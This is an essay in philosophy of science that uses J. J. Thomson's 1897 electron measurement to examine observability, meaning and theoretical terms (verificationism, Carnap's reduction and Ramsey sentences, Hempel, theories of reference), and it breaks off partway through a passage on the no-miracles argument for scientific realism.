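# Whether Science Gives Knowledge of Things No One Can Observe

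## What it means to know about something no one can observe

Much of modern science is about things that nobody can perceive. Chemists explain reactions by the behaviour of atoms, and physicists explain electric currents by the movement of electrons, yet no one has seen or felt an electron, and better eyesight would not help. Scientists learn about such things through instruments, and they need theories to interpret the readings. Philosophers of science disagree about what this inquiry yields. Scientific realists hold that it yields knowledge of the electrons themselves. Their opponents hold that it yields something less, such as reliable predictions of what people will observe. Other philosophers take a middle position, holding that it yields knowledge of only some aspects of the unobservable world. The dispute runs through most of twentieth-century philosophy of science and remains unsettled.

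The discovery of the electron is a good example because the steps from what people saw to what they concluded are few enough to follow one at a time.

### Thomson's measurement

In 1897 the Cambridge physicist J. J. Thomson was experimenting on cathode rays. When most of the air is pumped out of a glass tube and a high voltage is put between two electrodes inside it, something travels from the negative electrode (the cathode) and makes the glass at the far end glow. In *Cathode Rays*, published that October, Thomson reported that German physicists almost unanimously took the rays for a process in the aether, the medium that physicists then believed to fill all space. Others, including Thomson, took them for streams of negatively charged particles.

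Thomson's tube had two metal plugs with slits in them, which cut the rays down to a narrow beam. The beam ran between two parallel aluminium plates, 5 centimetres long and 1.5 centimetres apart, and ended as a small glowing patch on the glass, where he had pasted a scale. He saw the patch, the scale and the readings of some meters, and had to infer everything else.

The inference starts from a supposition, that the beam consists of particles, each with mass m and charge e. Thomson connected the plates to a battery, which set up an electric field of strength E between them, and the patch shifted. If the supposition is right, the field pushes each particle sideways with a force eE. He then ran a current through coils outside the tube. This produced a magnetic field of strength B, which pushes a charged particle moving at speed v with a force evB, and the coils stood so that this push opposed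 the first. He adjusted the current until the patch returned to its original place, as Smith explains in *J. J. Thomson and The Electron* (1997). At that setting the two forces cancel, so eE = evB, and

v = E/B.

The charge drops out, and the speed of the particles follows from a voltage and a current. This step takes for granted the laws for the force on a charge in each kind of field, some of which were fairly new in 1897. It also takes for granted that all the particles move at one speed, and that both fields are uniform along the plates and stop dead at the edges. (Real fields spill over a little.)

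With the magnetic field off, only the electric push remains. A particle spends a time l/v between plates of length l. By Newton's second law it accelerates sideways at eE/m, so it leaves the plates with a sideways speed of (eE/m)(l/v). The ratio of this to the forward speed v is, for small angles, the angle through which the beam has bent:

θ = eEl/(mv²).

Thomson got θ from the shift of the patch. Putting E/B in place of v and rearranging gives

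e/m = Eθ/(B²l).

The assumptions here are that Newton's law holds for bodies far too small to see, that the forward speed of the particles in the beam stays constant, and that they all have the same ratio of charge to mass.

In one run with air in the tube, the electric field E was 150 volts per centimetre, the magnetic field B was 5.5 gauss, and the beam bent by 8/110 of a radian, about four degrees. The particles' speed was about 28,000 kilometres per second, roughly a tenth of the speed of light. Thomson gave the ratio as mass over charge, and for this run he got 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ in the units of the day. The smallest value known before then, for the hydrogen ion in electrolysis (the splitting of substances by an electric current), was about 10⁻⁴, nearly a thousand times larger. The ratio did not change in any regular way when he used hydrogen or carbon dioxide instead of air, or replaced the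 aluminium cathode with a platinum one. He concluded that the particles, which he called corpuscles, were part of every kind of atom.

Smith sorts the assumptions by how much trouble they could cause. Ignoring the spill of the fields is fairly harmless, since Thomson could have corrected for it with a little more mathematics. The assumption that the particles share one speed and one ratio is more wishful, because it concerns the very quantities he was trying to find. The main safeguard is that the data should be irregular if the assumption is false, and to some extent they were. When a field deflected the patch, it spread into bright and dark bands, which seemed to mean that the particles were not all alike. Thomson measured to the brightest band, or to the middle if no band stood out. About a year later R. J. Strutt, still an undergraduate, traced the bands to the induction coil that powered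 the tube, which had given the particles different speeds. The assumption of a single speed was therefore false, but the most important assumption is that there are particles at all, since every line of the derivation depends on it.

### Two questions about electrons

Someone who doubts that Thomson learned anything about electrons might be doubting whether the word "electron" has a definite meaning. Thomson could not point at a corpuscle and name it. G. Johnstone Stoney had introduced the word some twenty years earlier for a basic unit of electric charge, positive or negative. In the early 1890s Joseph Larmor used it for a twist in the aether, a medium that physicists have since abandoned. George Fitzgerald, commenting on Thomson's first announcement, suggested that cathode rays were aetherial "free electrons", meaning to contrast them with Thomson's material corpuscles. Smith, who recounts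 this history, adds that Thomson was still avoiding the word in 1906, when virtually everyone else was using it for his corpuscles. Within about thirty years, then, the word had been used for a unit of charge, a twist in the aether, and a piece of matter. If such a word gets its meaning from the theory around it, it is fair to ask whether these physicists were all talking about the same thing, and what would settle that.

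The doubt might instead be about whether the evidence justifies belief in electrons. Someone can have this doubt while understanding the claim perfectly well. Fitzgerald understood Thomson's hypothesis and hoped it was right, but he objected that, on the same evidence, the mass in Thomson's ratio could be only the electrical inertia of a moving charge. Thomson also badly wanted to know whether m/e was small because the mass was small, the charge was large, or both. The ratio alone could not settle this. It required separate measurements of the charge, which Thomson made in 1898 and 1899 and Robert Millikan made later.

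The doubt about meaning is somewhat more basic than the doubt about evidence. A clear claim may still lack support, but evidence cannot support a sentence that has no definite meaning. If "electron" had no definite meaning, the quality of Thomson's data would not matter.

### Observable and unobservable

Philosophers use "observable" more narrowly than scientists do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* counts as observable whatever people can perceive with their unaided senses under favourable conditions, such as planets and platypuses. Proteins and protons are unobservable. Favourable conditions can include being close enough to see the object. Bas van Fraassen, the philosopher who has relied most on the distinction, counts the moons of Jupiter as observable, although astronomers find them with telescopes, because astronauts could see them from close up. The encyclopedia's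 *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) quotes him on this point. No one could see an electron by getting closer to it. By this definition, Thomson's glowing patch is observable, but the particles he took to be its cause are not, however good the apparatus.

Physicists speak differently, and the standard example is how they talk about the sun. Fowler explains in *The Case of the Missing Solar Neutrinos* (1978) that energy released by fusion at the sun's centre may take ten million years to reach the surface. Sunlight is therefore poor evidence about what the core is doing now. The same fusion produces neutrinos, particles that interact with matter so rarely that nearly all pass straight out of the sun. In the 1960s a group of physicists planned to detect a few of them in perchloroethylene, a chlorine-rich liquid in which a neutrino can turn a chlorine nucleus into argon. One of the group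 recalled in the CERN Courier that they wanted to "use neutrinos to look into the interior of the Sun".

Dudley Shapere (1982), in *The Concept of Observation in Science and Philosophy*, thought it proper to call the detection of solar neutrinos direct observation of the sun's centre. Nobody perceives the centre, but physicists have enough background information about neutrinos to learn about it from them. Linden (1992), in *Shapere on Observation*, objected that even a repaired version of this account does not give a sufficient condition for observing something.

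A physicist who reports observing the sun's core and a philosopher who calls neutrinos unobservable can agree on all the facts. The physicist is distinguishing direct from indirect information, while the philosopher is distinguishing what the unaided senses can detect from what they can't. The debate about realism concerns the philosopher's distinction, though it is disputed whether that distinction can support the conclusions van Fraassen draws from it.

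### Justified without being certain

On the usual account in epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge, to know something a person must believe it, be right, and have a good justification. A further condition has to rule out beliefs that are right by luck, as when somebody reads the correct time off a stopped clock. Justification is whatever makes a belief rationally well supported, which raises the question of how strong the support has to be.

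Fallibilism is the view that the justification for a belief is never conclusive. However much evidence someone has, and however carefully she uses it, rational doubt remains possible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallibilism* warns against confusing this view with the claim that all beliefs, or all scientific theories, are false. Fallibilism does not amount to scepticism either. Most epistemologists accept it and still think that people know a great deal on grounds that fall short of proof.

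Thomson's measurements show that a belief can be justified but wrong. In his second method of finding m/e, the beam delivered its charge and heat to a collector at the end of the tube. Two of the three tubes he built for this gave values between about 0.3 and 0.6 × 10⁻⁷, well below those he got from the balanced fields. He judged them too low because the rays made the gas in the tube conduct electricity, so some of the charge leaked away before he could measure it, which would lower the result. The leak was real and gave him good reason to doubt these values. But the value accepted today, about 0.57 × 10⁻⁷, is within the range he distrusted and about half of what he got by the method he preferred. He was wrong about the number, but the same readings also justified his correct belief that the ratio is far smaller than that of any ion.

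Some philosophers would drop the requirement of truth. Norton (2026), in *Empiricism, Epistemology and the Gettier Problem*, argues that strong evidence is the most anyone can have for a claim about the world, and that knowledge should therefore just be well-justified belief. This is a minority view. The choice of definition matters little for electrons, because the disputed part is the justification on either definition. It matters more that the same standard apply to observable and unobservable things. Nobody has conclusive proof that there are tables, so a demand for certainty would rule out knowledge of tables as well as electrons, and hardly anyone in the debate about realism wants to give up knowledge of tables.

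### Testing hypotheses in groups

Fallibilism applies to beliefs of every sort, but one difficulty in testing them is especially plain in physics. Early in the twentieth century, the French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that a physicist can never test a hypothesis by itself. To get a prediction out of it, she must add auxiliary assumptions, which are background claims about the instruments, the conditions and the other laws involved. If a hypothesis H and auxiliary assumptions A₁, A₂ and so on together imply a result O, and O fails to occur, then at least one of H, A₁, A₂, … is false, but she cannot infer which one from that failure alone.

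One of Duhem's examples is Newton's theory that light consists of tiny projectiles. Newton combined this with assumptions about how transparent bodies attract and repel the projectiles, and together these implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly. François Arago, who had proposed the test, seems to have thought that such a result would refute the projectile theory. Duhem replied that it refuted only the combination, and physicists who cared enough about the projectiles could probably have kept them and changed something else. He compared the physicist to a doctor, who cannot take the patient apart and must work out which organ is at fault from the symptoms of the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can examine the wheels one by one.

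This point concerns how to respond when a prediction fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* calls it holist underdetermination and distinguishes it from contrastive underdetermination, in which the same evidence fits two or more rival theories equally well. A person could accept holist underdetermination and still doubt that the contrastive kind is common.

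In 1883 Heinrich Hertz passed cathode rays between electrified plates and saw no deflection. Charged particles should have been deflected unless they were moving at a speed Hertz thought scarcely probable, so he counted the result against the hypothesis that the rays were charged particles. But the prediction also assumed a lasting electric field between the plates. Thomson repeated the experiment and at first got the same result. He then found that ions from the conducting gas in the tube had collected on the plates and cancelled the field. In a better vacuum the rays were deflected, and he could detect the deflection with as little as two volts across the plates. So he kept the particle hypothesis and gave up the assumption that the field had lasted in the earlier trials. He had independent evidence for this, because he had measured how well the gas conducted and found that its conductivity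 fell rapidly as he pumped more of it out. That measurement relied on an electrometer, and so on the theory of how electrometers work.

### What realists are committed to

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on realism divides the position into three commitments. The metaphysical commitment is that the world scientists investigate exists independently of what anyone thinks about it. The semantic commitment is that scientific claims should be read literally. Sankey's example in *What is Scientific Realism?* is "Electrons have negative charge", which is true if and only if electrons have negative charge. A realist does not treat this sentence as shorthand for a claim about observable things such as glowing patches. The epistemic commitment is that our best theories give us knowledge of this world, including its unobservable parts. Realists generally accept that even these theories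 could be mistaken, and they usually claim only that the theories are approximately true.

The best-known form of logical empiricism, the movement that grew up around the Vienna Circle of philosophers and scientists between the world wars, rejected the second commitment. On that view, "electron" gets its meaning only through links to observable things, so it might mean a white streak in a cloud chamber. Several logical empiricists also held that it makes no sense to ask whether electrons are real apart from some chosen theoretical framework, which conflicts with the first commitment as well. Van Fraassen's constructive empiricism takes claims about unobservable things literally but rejects the third commitment. A constructive empiricist believes that a good theory is empirically adequate, meaning right about everything observable, and suspends judgement on the rest.

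Entity realism and structural realism both accept a narrower version of the third commitment. Entity realists believe in the unobservable things that experimenters can manipulate to produce further effects, but are more doubtful about the theories that describe them. Structural realists claim to know only how unobservable things are related, not what their natures are. A more radical version of structural realism holds that no things underlie the relations, so there are no unknown natures.

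Coherentism fits the scheme less neatly because it is a view about justification in general. Coherentists hold that beliefs are justified by how well they support one another, with no need for a foundation of beliefs that are secure on their own. A coherentist can accept all three realist commitments and differ from other realists only about what it takes to justify the third. On a coherence theory of truth, however, a belief's truth consists in its fit with other beliefs, and Sankey finds it hard to see how any such theory could be reconciled with a world that is independent of thought.

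## Whether a scientific concept must be tied to experience to have meaning

Many logical empiricists refused to read claims about electrons literally because they doubted that a word with no link to experience means anything. Suppose someone says that some bodies are *blig*, that everything blig is also *blag*, and that everything blag is blig. When asked how to tell whether a body is blig, she replies that it makes no difference to anything anyone could see, hear or measure. Her sentences are grammatical and consistent, but even someone who memorized them wouldn't know what she was talking about. "Electron" is also a word for something no one has perceived, and physicists explain it with similar words, such as "charge" and "field". If none of these words had any connection with experience, physics would be no more meaningful than the theory of blig. The meaning of "electron" therefore seems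 to depend in some way on things people can observe, such as glowing patches and meter readings.

### From sensations to sentences

David Hume tied meaning directly to experience. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), he held that every simple idea copies an earlier impression, his word for a sensation or feeling. He proposed testing a suspect philosophical term by looking for the impression behind it. If there was none, the term was empty. When he applied this test to "necessary connection", he found no such impression in causes and effects themselves, only a feeling of expectation in people who had often seen one follow the other. Hume let people combine simple ideas into complex ones, so he could have made sense of a very small moving body, but it is harder to say which impression the idea of negative charge could copy.

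The physicist Percy Bridgman tied the meaning of concepts to procedures rather than sensations. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), the founding text of operationalism, he identified a concept with the operations people use to apply it. On this view, the length of a table is what someone finds by laying rods end to end. Bridgman accepted the awkward consequence that different operations define different concepts, so the distance an astronomer calculates from starlight is not length in the same sense. By this standard, Thomson's two methods of finding m/e measured different quantities, and he had no reason to wonder why their results disagreed.

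Verificationists required whole sentences to be tied to experience. According to their slogan, the meaning of a sentence is its method of verification, so a sentence that nobody could verify even in principle has no factual meaning. In support of this, Rudolf Carnap (1936) reasoned in *Testability and Meaning* that someone who knows when a sentence would turn out true knows what it means, and that two sentences have the same meaning if they would turn out true under the same conditions.

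In the same paper, though, Carnap stopped requiring strict verification. A law of physics covers infinitely many places and times, and people can check only finitely many. He thought that even "There is a white sheet of paper on this table" cannot be strictly verified, because it implies an endless series of predictions about what further looks and chemical tests would show. He therefore required only that a sentence be confirmable, meaning that we know which observations would count in its favour.

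This much looser link proved hard to state without making every sentence meaningful. A. J. Ayer proposed that a statement is meaningful if, together with other premises, it implies an observation statement that those premises do not imply alone. Isaiah Berlin objected, as David Kaplan recounts in *Significance and Analyticity*, that nearly any sentence meets this criterion. For example, "The Absolute is perfect" and the premise "If the Absolute is perfect, this patch is glowing" together imply that the patch is glowing, which the premise alone does not imply. Ayer changed his criterion, but Alonzo Church then showed that, given three independent observation sentences, the new version makes every sentence or its negation meaningful.

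### The trouble with "soluble"

The tightest way to tie a word to experience is to define it in observable terms, so that anyone can replace it with its definition. Carnap's example of a word that resists this is "soluble in water". Let Wxt mean that body x is in water at time t, and Dxt that x dissolves at t. The obvious definition is that a body is soluble if it dissolves whenever it is in water:

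Sx ↔ ∀t(Wxt → Dxt).

In standard logic an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first part is false. Carnap considered a wooden match that burnt up yesterday without ever touching water. The first part is false of this match at every time, so the right-hand side of the definition is true and the match counts as soluble, as does everything else that never touches water.

Carl Hempel (1958), in *The Theoretician's Dilemma*, pointed out the same fault in a definition from psychology. Edward Tolman and his colleagues had explained what it means for a rat to expect food at a certain place: if the rat is hungry, has learned one path, and now finds that path blocked, it will run down another path that points straight at the place. Read as a definition, this makes every rat that has never been in the maze expect food there. Hempel did not think it helped to say that a soluble body *would* dissolve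 if put in water, because he found the idea of causal necessity behind this "would" too unclear itself.

Carnap's own repair was to rearrange the parts:

∀x∀t[Wxt → (Sx ↔ Dxt)].

Carnap used what he called a reduction sentence to introduce the word "soluble": if anything is in water, then it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. Unlike a definition that calls a thing soluble if it dissolves whenever it is in water, this sentence doesn't imply that a match burnt before it ever touched water was soluble. But it also leaves the word without a meaning for anything that is never put in water. Carnap called these cases a region of indeterminateness and expected scientists to shrink it by adding laws. For example, if two bodies of the same substance are either both soluble or both insoluble, then the match was insoluble, because other pieces of wood don't dissolve. This law doesn't settle whether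 a substance is soluble if no one has ever put any of it in water.

Because scientists can add reduction sentences one at a time, they can tie one word to several procedures, which Bridgman could not allow. Physicists can measure an electric current by the heat it produces in a wire, by how far it deflects a magnetic needle, or by the silver it separates out of a solution, and Carnap would give "current" a reduction sentence for each. But together these sentences imply that a certain deflection goes with a certain quantity of silver. An experiment could refute that, so nobody can make it true by deciding how to use a word. The sentences that help give "current" its meaning therefore also make a claim about the world, and they no longer divide neatly into definitions and discoveries.

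Reduction sentences still suit dispositions such as solubility better than they suit the quantities of physics. A body that sits in water and does not dissolve is not soluble, but a needle that stays still does not show whether a current is flowing, because a magnetic storm might be interfering. Numbers are a further difficulty. By geometry, a square with sides of 100 centimetres has a diagonal of 100√2 centimetres, but as Hempel noted, laying down rods never yields an irrational number. More generally, people can tell apart only finitely many observable situations, while a physical theory allows infinitely many lengths, so most of those lengths have no observable test of their own.

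### Meaning through the network

By 1956 Carnap no longer required every theoretical term to have its own link to experience. He divided the language of science into an observational part and a theoretical part, joined by correspondence rules. Under one such rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Reconstruction of Scientific Theories* takes from his 1956 paper, if one observable body is heavier than another, then the mass at the first body's location is greater than the mass at the second's. A rule may also be probabilistic. The rules interpret some theoretical terms directly, and the others get what meaning they have from the laws that connect them to those terms.

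In Thomson's experiment, roughly, one rule connects the bending of the beam with the position of the glowing patch, and others connect the strengths of the fields with meter readings. No rule directly connects the ratio e/m with anything observable. It is connected through the laws of motion and electricity from which Thomson derived his equation for it.

Carnap called such an interpretation partial, because the laws and rules allow more than one way of understanding the theoretical terms, and physicists can narrow the choice later by adding more laws and rules. He did not think this made the terms obscure. In a 1939 passage quoted in Michael Friedman's *Carnap's Philosophical Neutrality Between Realism and Instrumentalism* (2012), Carnap imagined someone asking a physicist what the symbol ψ in quantum mechanics means. The physicist cannot translate it into everyday language but knows how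 to derive testable predictions with it, and Carnap held that science needs no other kind of understanding. He thought the same was already true of the symbol for the electric field in the nineteenth century.

If a term can get its meaning through other terms, some test is needed to exclude meaningless ones such as "blig". Carnap's test applies to terms one after another. A term passes if some sentence about it, combined with the theory, the correspondence rules and a sentence using only terms that have already passed, yields an observable prediction that would not follow without it. "Blig" fails because it is connected only with "blag".

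In a December 1959 talk, Kaplan showed that two definitions can undo this. Suppose, to simplify his example, that the theory also contains "electron" and "proton", and that the existence of electrons implies one observable result and the existence of protons another. We then define a thing as *zig* if it is blig and there are electrons, and as *zag* if it is not blig or there are protons. "Everything is zig" implies that there are electrons, and so an observable result, so "zig" passes. Given that something is zig, and therefore blig, "Everything is zag" implies that there are protons, so "zag" passes. Given that something is zag, "Everything is blig" implies that there are protons, so "blig" passes as well, even though the definitions are only abbreviations and add no information about blig.

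Kaplan's other result goes the opposite way: by splitting terms, he turned a theory with several significant terms into one with none. If we replace "electron" throughout the theory with "both P and Q", where P and Q are new words, every observable consequence stays the same. But neither new word yields a prediction without the other, so neither can pass the test first.

Kaplan admitted that Carnap had limited the test to primitive terms, those without definitions, which blocks the trick with "zig" and "zag". But he answered that someone could introduce the same two words as primitives and add their definitions as laws. By a standard Carnap proposed in 1958, the enlarged theory would have no more factual content than the old one, and "blig" would still pass. The limit also does not prevent the splitting, since P and Q are already primitive. The test's result therefore depends on how someone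 writes the theory, which is a serious fault in a test of whether the theory's words mean anything.

### A theory without the word "electron"

At the meeting where Kaplan spoke, Carnap presented a different approach that abandons testing terms one at a time. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had described its central device in 1929. Psillos (2000), in *Rudolf Carnap's 'Theoretical Concepts in Science'*, recounts that Carnap presented this device in 1955 as his own new idea, then conceded priority to a colleague. Carnap later saw a reference to Ramsey in Hempel's paper, looked up the passage in Ramsey's book, and found that he had once underlined it himself.

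A toy theory of electrons with three lines is enough to show how the device works:

1. If the end of a tube glows, electrons are streaming through the tube.
2. If electrons are streaming through a tube that has a metal cup in it, a meter wired to the cup moves.
3. If electrons are streaming through a tube that has a metal strip in it, the strip gets warm.

Write G for "its end glows", E for "electrons are streaming through it", C for "it has a cup in it", N for "the meter moves", M for "it has a strip in it" and W for "the strip gets warm". Only E is theoretical. The whole theory, T, is

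∀x[(Gx → Ex) ∧ (Ex ∧ Cx → Nx) ∧ (Ex ∧ Mx → Wx)].

To get its Ramsey sentence, replace E with a variable X and put "there is a property X such that" in front:

∃X∀x[(Gx → Xx) ∧ (Xx ∧ Cx → Nx) ∧ (Xx ∧ Mx → Wx)].

In other words, the claim can be stated without the word "electron": there is some property that every glowing tube has, that moves the meter when there is a cup, and that warms the strip when there is a strip.

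The Ramsey sentence has exactly the same observable consequences as T. For example, both imply that the meter moves in every glowing tube with a cup, and that the strip gets warm in every glowing tube with a strip. The Ramsey sentence implies these by way of X instead of E. To prove the general claim, suppose that T implies some sentence O that does not contain E. The derivation of O uses nothing about E except what is in T, so it works equally well for any property that fits the three lines, and the Ramsey sentence guarantees that there is one. In the other direction, T implies its Ramsey sentence, because if the three lines are true of E, then they are true of something. T therefore implies everything that the Ramsey sentence implies.

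What T adds to its Ramsey sentence is the connection with the word "electron". Carnap expressed it in a conditional that philosophers now call the Carnap sentence:

Ramsey sentence of T → T.

The Carnap sentence is then the conditional that if any property fits the three lines, having electrons streaming through it is such a property. The Ramsey sentence and the Carnap sentence are together logically equivalent to the theory T. Carnap held that the Ramsey sentence contains everything factual in the theory, while the Carnap sentence, which has no observable consequences beyond truths of logic, only fixes how to use the theory's terms. This let him separate meaning from fact, which he had not managed to do with reduction sentences, but only for the theory as a whole. One drawback is that a theoretical statement can no longer be made separately from the rest of the theory. As Psillos explains,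 to report yesterday's temperature in Santa Barbara in Ramsey's way, someone would first have to state the entire theory of temperature.

It is less clear that the Ramsey sentence contains all the facts. In the toy theory, the observable property of glowing can fit all three lines. Every glowing tube glows, and if the two observable generalisations are true, glowing tubes with cups move meters and glowing tubes with strips warm them. So the Ramsey sentence is true whenever those two generalisations are, whether or not there is anything in the tube. The mathematician M. H. A. Newman had raised a more general objection of this kind in 1928. Hempel complained that a Ramsey sentence avoids hypothetical entities only in name, since it still implies that something fills their role. According to Friedman, Carnap replied that the entities need only be mathematical ones, such as classes of numbers.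 His reply fits the toy theory well enough, but most people who believe in electrons think they believe in more than mathematical entities.

### The theoretician's dilemma

If physicists can drop the word "electron" without losing any observable consequences, they might wonder why they ever needed it. The psychologists Clark Hull and B. F. Skinner had already asked why anyone should explain behaviour by inner states between an observable stimulus and response when a law could connect the two directly. Hempel turned this thought into a dilemma. Either theoretical terms serve their purpose of connecting observable things with one another, or they do not. If they do, they are unnecessary because a law connecting those things directly would serve as well, and if they do not, they are surely unnecessary.

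The argument is plainly right for a term with an explicit definition. A solid floats on a liquid if its specific gravity is lower, but specific gravity is weight divided by volume, so the law can be stated using only "weight" and "volume". "Electron" has no such definition, but a theorem that the logician William Craig published in 1953 covers this case too. It applies to any theory whose axioms and rules are definite enough for a machine to check, however the theory's vocabulary is divided into observational and theoretical words. Craig gave a mechanical procedure for writing a second theory that uses only the observational words and has exactly the same observational consequences as the first.

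The recipe is less useful than it sounds. It lists all the observational consequences, removes some of the repetitions, and makes every remaining item an axiom. The result is an infinite list, rather like a table of every product in place of the rules of multiplication.

Hempel's stronger reply was that theories support probable inferences as well as deductions. In his example, anything that is white phosphorus smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine, vegetable oils and ether, and burns the skin. It also has an ignition temperature of 30°C, and anything with that ignition temperature bursts into flame in air warmer than 30°C. Hempel treats "white phosphorus" and "ignition temperature" as theoretical terms and the rest as observable. None of these statements gives an observable sign that proves something is white phosphorus. So they don't allow anyone to deduce an observable prediction from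 other observations, beyond what logic alone allows, and Craig's recipe produces only empty truths of logic. Yet a chemist who finds a lump with the smell, the solubilities and the burns can reasonably conclude that it is probably white phosphorus, and so will probably burst into flame in air warmer than 30°C. She needs the theoretical term to make that prediction, and Craig's replacement would not have helped her.

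This refutes the dilemma as Hempel posed it, since a term can serve its purpose and still be hard to replace. It also raises a problem for Ramsey's method. The Ramsey sentence for the phosphorus theory is trivially true, because a property that nothing has would fit all the statements in it. On Carnap's account the theory then has no factual content, so "White phosphorus smells of garlic" would be true by meaning alone. That is hard to believe, because someone could refute the claim by smelling white phosphorus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies on Carnap's behalf that if chemists already understand "white phosphorus" from some richer theory, that theory is the one to turn into a Ramsey sentence. This defence seems right for chemistry, but it means that Carnap's division between meaning and fact depends on first deciding how much of a science to count as one theory.

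### Roles and causes

David Lewis thought Carnap had given up too early on definitions. In 1970 he proposed defining theoretical terms using words that people understood before the theory was introduced. These words need not refer to observable things. On his view, "electron" means roughly "the thing that does what the theory says electrons do". Similarly, a detective might use "X" to mean whoever took the key, forged the letter and left by the window, and then look for someone who did all three.

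Carnap allowed several things to fit the description, because physicists could narrow it down later, but Lewis required exactly one. If nothing fits, or if several things do, the term refers to nothing. The toy theory fails this requirement, since glowing fits its three lines and other properties may too. Lewis later suggested counting only natural properties, those that mark real kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013) describes this as a way to make it plausible again that exactly one thing fits. Without a limit of this kind, his account faces a problem much like Carnap's.

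A more pressing problem is that if "electron" means whatever fits the whole of a theory, one false claim in the theory leaves the word referring to nothing. Larmor described the electron as a twist in the aether, which does not exist. Niels Bohr later gave electrons definite orbits, an idea physicists have since abandoned. On this strict reading, neither man was talking about anything, and physicists never discovered that Bohr was wrong about electrons, because he had no beliefs about them. Lewis allowed the word to refer to something that fits the theory closely enough. This helps, but he then needed to explain which of the theory's claims matter most.

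Hilary Putnam avoided the problem by making reference depend on causes instead of descriptions. In the 1970s he and Saul Kripke argued that an initial act of naming can fix what a name refers to, and that speakers can then pass the name on with the same reference, even if everyone's beliefs about the thing are mistaken. No one can point at an electron, but a physicist can introduce the word for whatever causes certain effects, such as the bending of the rays in Thomson's tube. If those effects have one cause, then Thomson, Bohr and a physicist today can all refer to it while disagreeing about nearly everything else, which makes sense of how scientists can correct one another.

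The causal account also makes it very easy for a word to refer. If a word refers to whatever causes the phenomena it was meant to explain, then almost any theory of a real phenomenon refers successfully, however wrong it is. Eighteenth-century chemists introduced "phlogiston" as the name for whatever is responsible for burning, which they took to be a substance that escapes from the burning body. On the causal account, they would have been referring to oxygen all along, although burning consumes oxygen instead of releasing it. Larry Laudan made this kind of objection in 1984 against realists who said that "aether" had referred to the electromagnetic field.

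The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a purely causal account leaves out meaning, since scientists also have to know what they are talking about, and notes that Putnam himself later abandoned it. It finds more promise in a compromise Psillos proposed in 1999, in which a term refers to whatever satisfies a core description of how its referent produces its effects. Physicists could keep the term "electron" through many changes of theory because its core description, a negatively charged part of every atom with a certain ratio of charge to mass, stayed roughly the same from Thomson onwards. "Phlogiston" refers to nothing because nothing satisfies its core description. This seems to me the right sort of account, although Psillos did not explain how to tell without hindsight which properties belong in the core.

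### Terms or whole theories

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, has revived the old demand and applied it to beliefs. In *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)* (2007), he recommends asking what each belief leads one to expect, and discarding any that produce no expectations. He imagines an English professor who teaches that a certain author is a "post-utopian". The students can repeat this in an exam and connect it with other labels, but they expect nothing different from the author's books. Their beliefs are connected only with one another, like those about blig. Yudkowsky accepts beliefs about things nobody perceives if they help make a prediction. Someone who knows the height of a building and the strength of gravity can work out when she will hear a ball dropped from it hit the ground, though neither belief by itself tells her what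 to expect.

Some beliefs seem to fail even this generous test. In *Belief in the Implied Invisible* (2008), Yudkowsky considers a spaceship that travels so far away that no signal from it can ever return, because the universe is expanding. No one left behind will have any experience that depends on whether the ship still exists. Yudkowsky thinks they should still believe it does, because its survival follows from physical laws they have tested elsewhere. A version of those laws in which ships vanish at a certain distance would be more complicated without making better predictions. He does not think this reasoning justifies belief in invisible things that the laws do not imply.

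One can dispute whether simplicity is a good reason for belief, but the example also bears on meaning. A strict verificationist would have to say that "The ship still exists" became meaningless at the moment of the last possible signal. That is hard to accept, because the sentence contains no new words and people understood it the day before. Its words got their connection with experience in other sentences and keep it in this one.

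So the link to experience need not hold for each sentence, or even for each term. Many quantities in physics have no observable test of their own, and e/m had none in Thomson's experiment. But it can't be enough that a theory as a whole has observable consequences. Hempel described a mock theory of learning that consists of some axioms of geometry, stated in uninterpreted words, and a rule that if these axioms are true, then certain observed facts about learning hold. The theory therefore has observable consequences, and by his own standard of partial interpretation its terms count as meaningful. He accepted this and said only that the theory was a bad one. It seems better to say that its geometrical words have no meaning in it, because any other axioms would have given the same observable consequences.

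To have meaning, then, a term must belong to a theory that is connected with experience, and it must contribute to the predictions or inferences people make with that theory. If physicists deleted every claim about electrons and put nothing in their place, they would lose many predictions and many inferences of the kind that Hempel's chemist made, but they would lose none by deleting every claim about blig. Kaplan's results are good evidence that no simple formal test will separate the two kinds of term, since rewriting a theory can change the test's result without changing what the theory is good for. People have to judge what a term contributes by looking at how scientists use it. The theory does not have to include all of science, which W. V. Quine took to be the unit of meaning, since Thomson needed mechanics and the laws of electricity to give sense to his ratio but did not need botany.

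## Scientific realism: success as evidence that theories are true

False theories can be useful. Sailors have long found their way by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns around the earth. So even if the word "electron" gets its meaning from the predictions it helps physicists make, this does not show that their claims about electrons are true. Scientific realists answer that our best theories are far more successful than the sailors' model, and that this success would be very hard to understand if the theories were not at least approximately true.

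### Coincidences and miracles

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart argued in 1963 that the behaviour of laboratory instruments is evidence that electrons exist. Galvanometers and cloud chambers behave just as they would if there were electrons, which Smart thought would be a "cosmic coincidence" if there were none. Lyons (2025), in *Scientific Realism*, follows the argument through Smart's later work, where Smart wrote that anyone who denies electrons must believe in "innumerable lucky accidents".

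While Smart was explaining facts about instruments, Hilary Putnam wanted to explain why the predictions of theories so often come true. In 1975 he wrote that every philosophy except realism would "make the success of science a miracle", and his argument has since been known as the miracle argument, or the no-miracles argument. Richard Boyd applied the same reasoning to scientific methods. Physicists rely on theories they already accept when they build instruments and decide which hypotheses to test, and these methods keep producing theories that predict well. Boyd thought the best explanation was that the accepted theories are approximately true.

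Stathis Psillos defended this argument in 1999, but only for mature theories with a record of successful prediction. In *Small-r realism*, Norton (2026) quotes Psillos's conclusion that the things these theories describe exist, or at least things very similar to them do.

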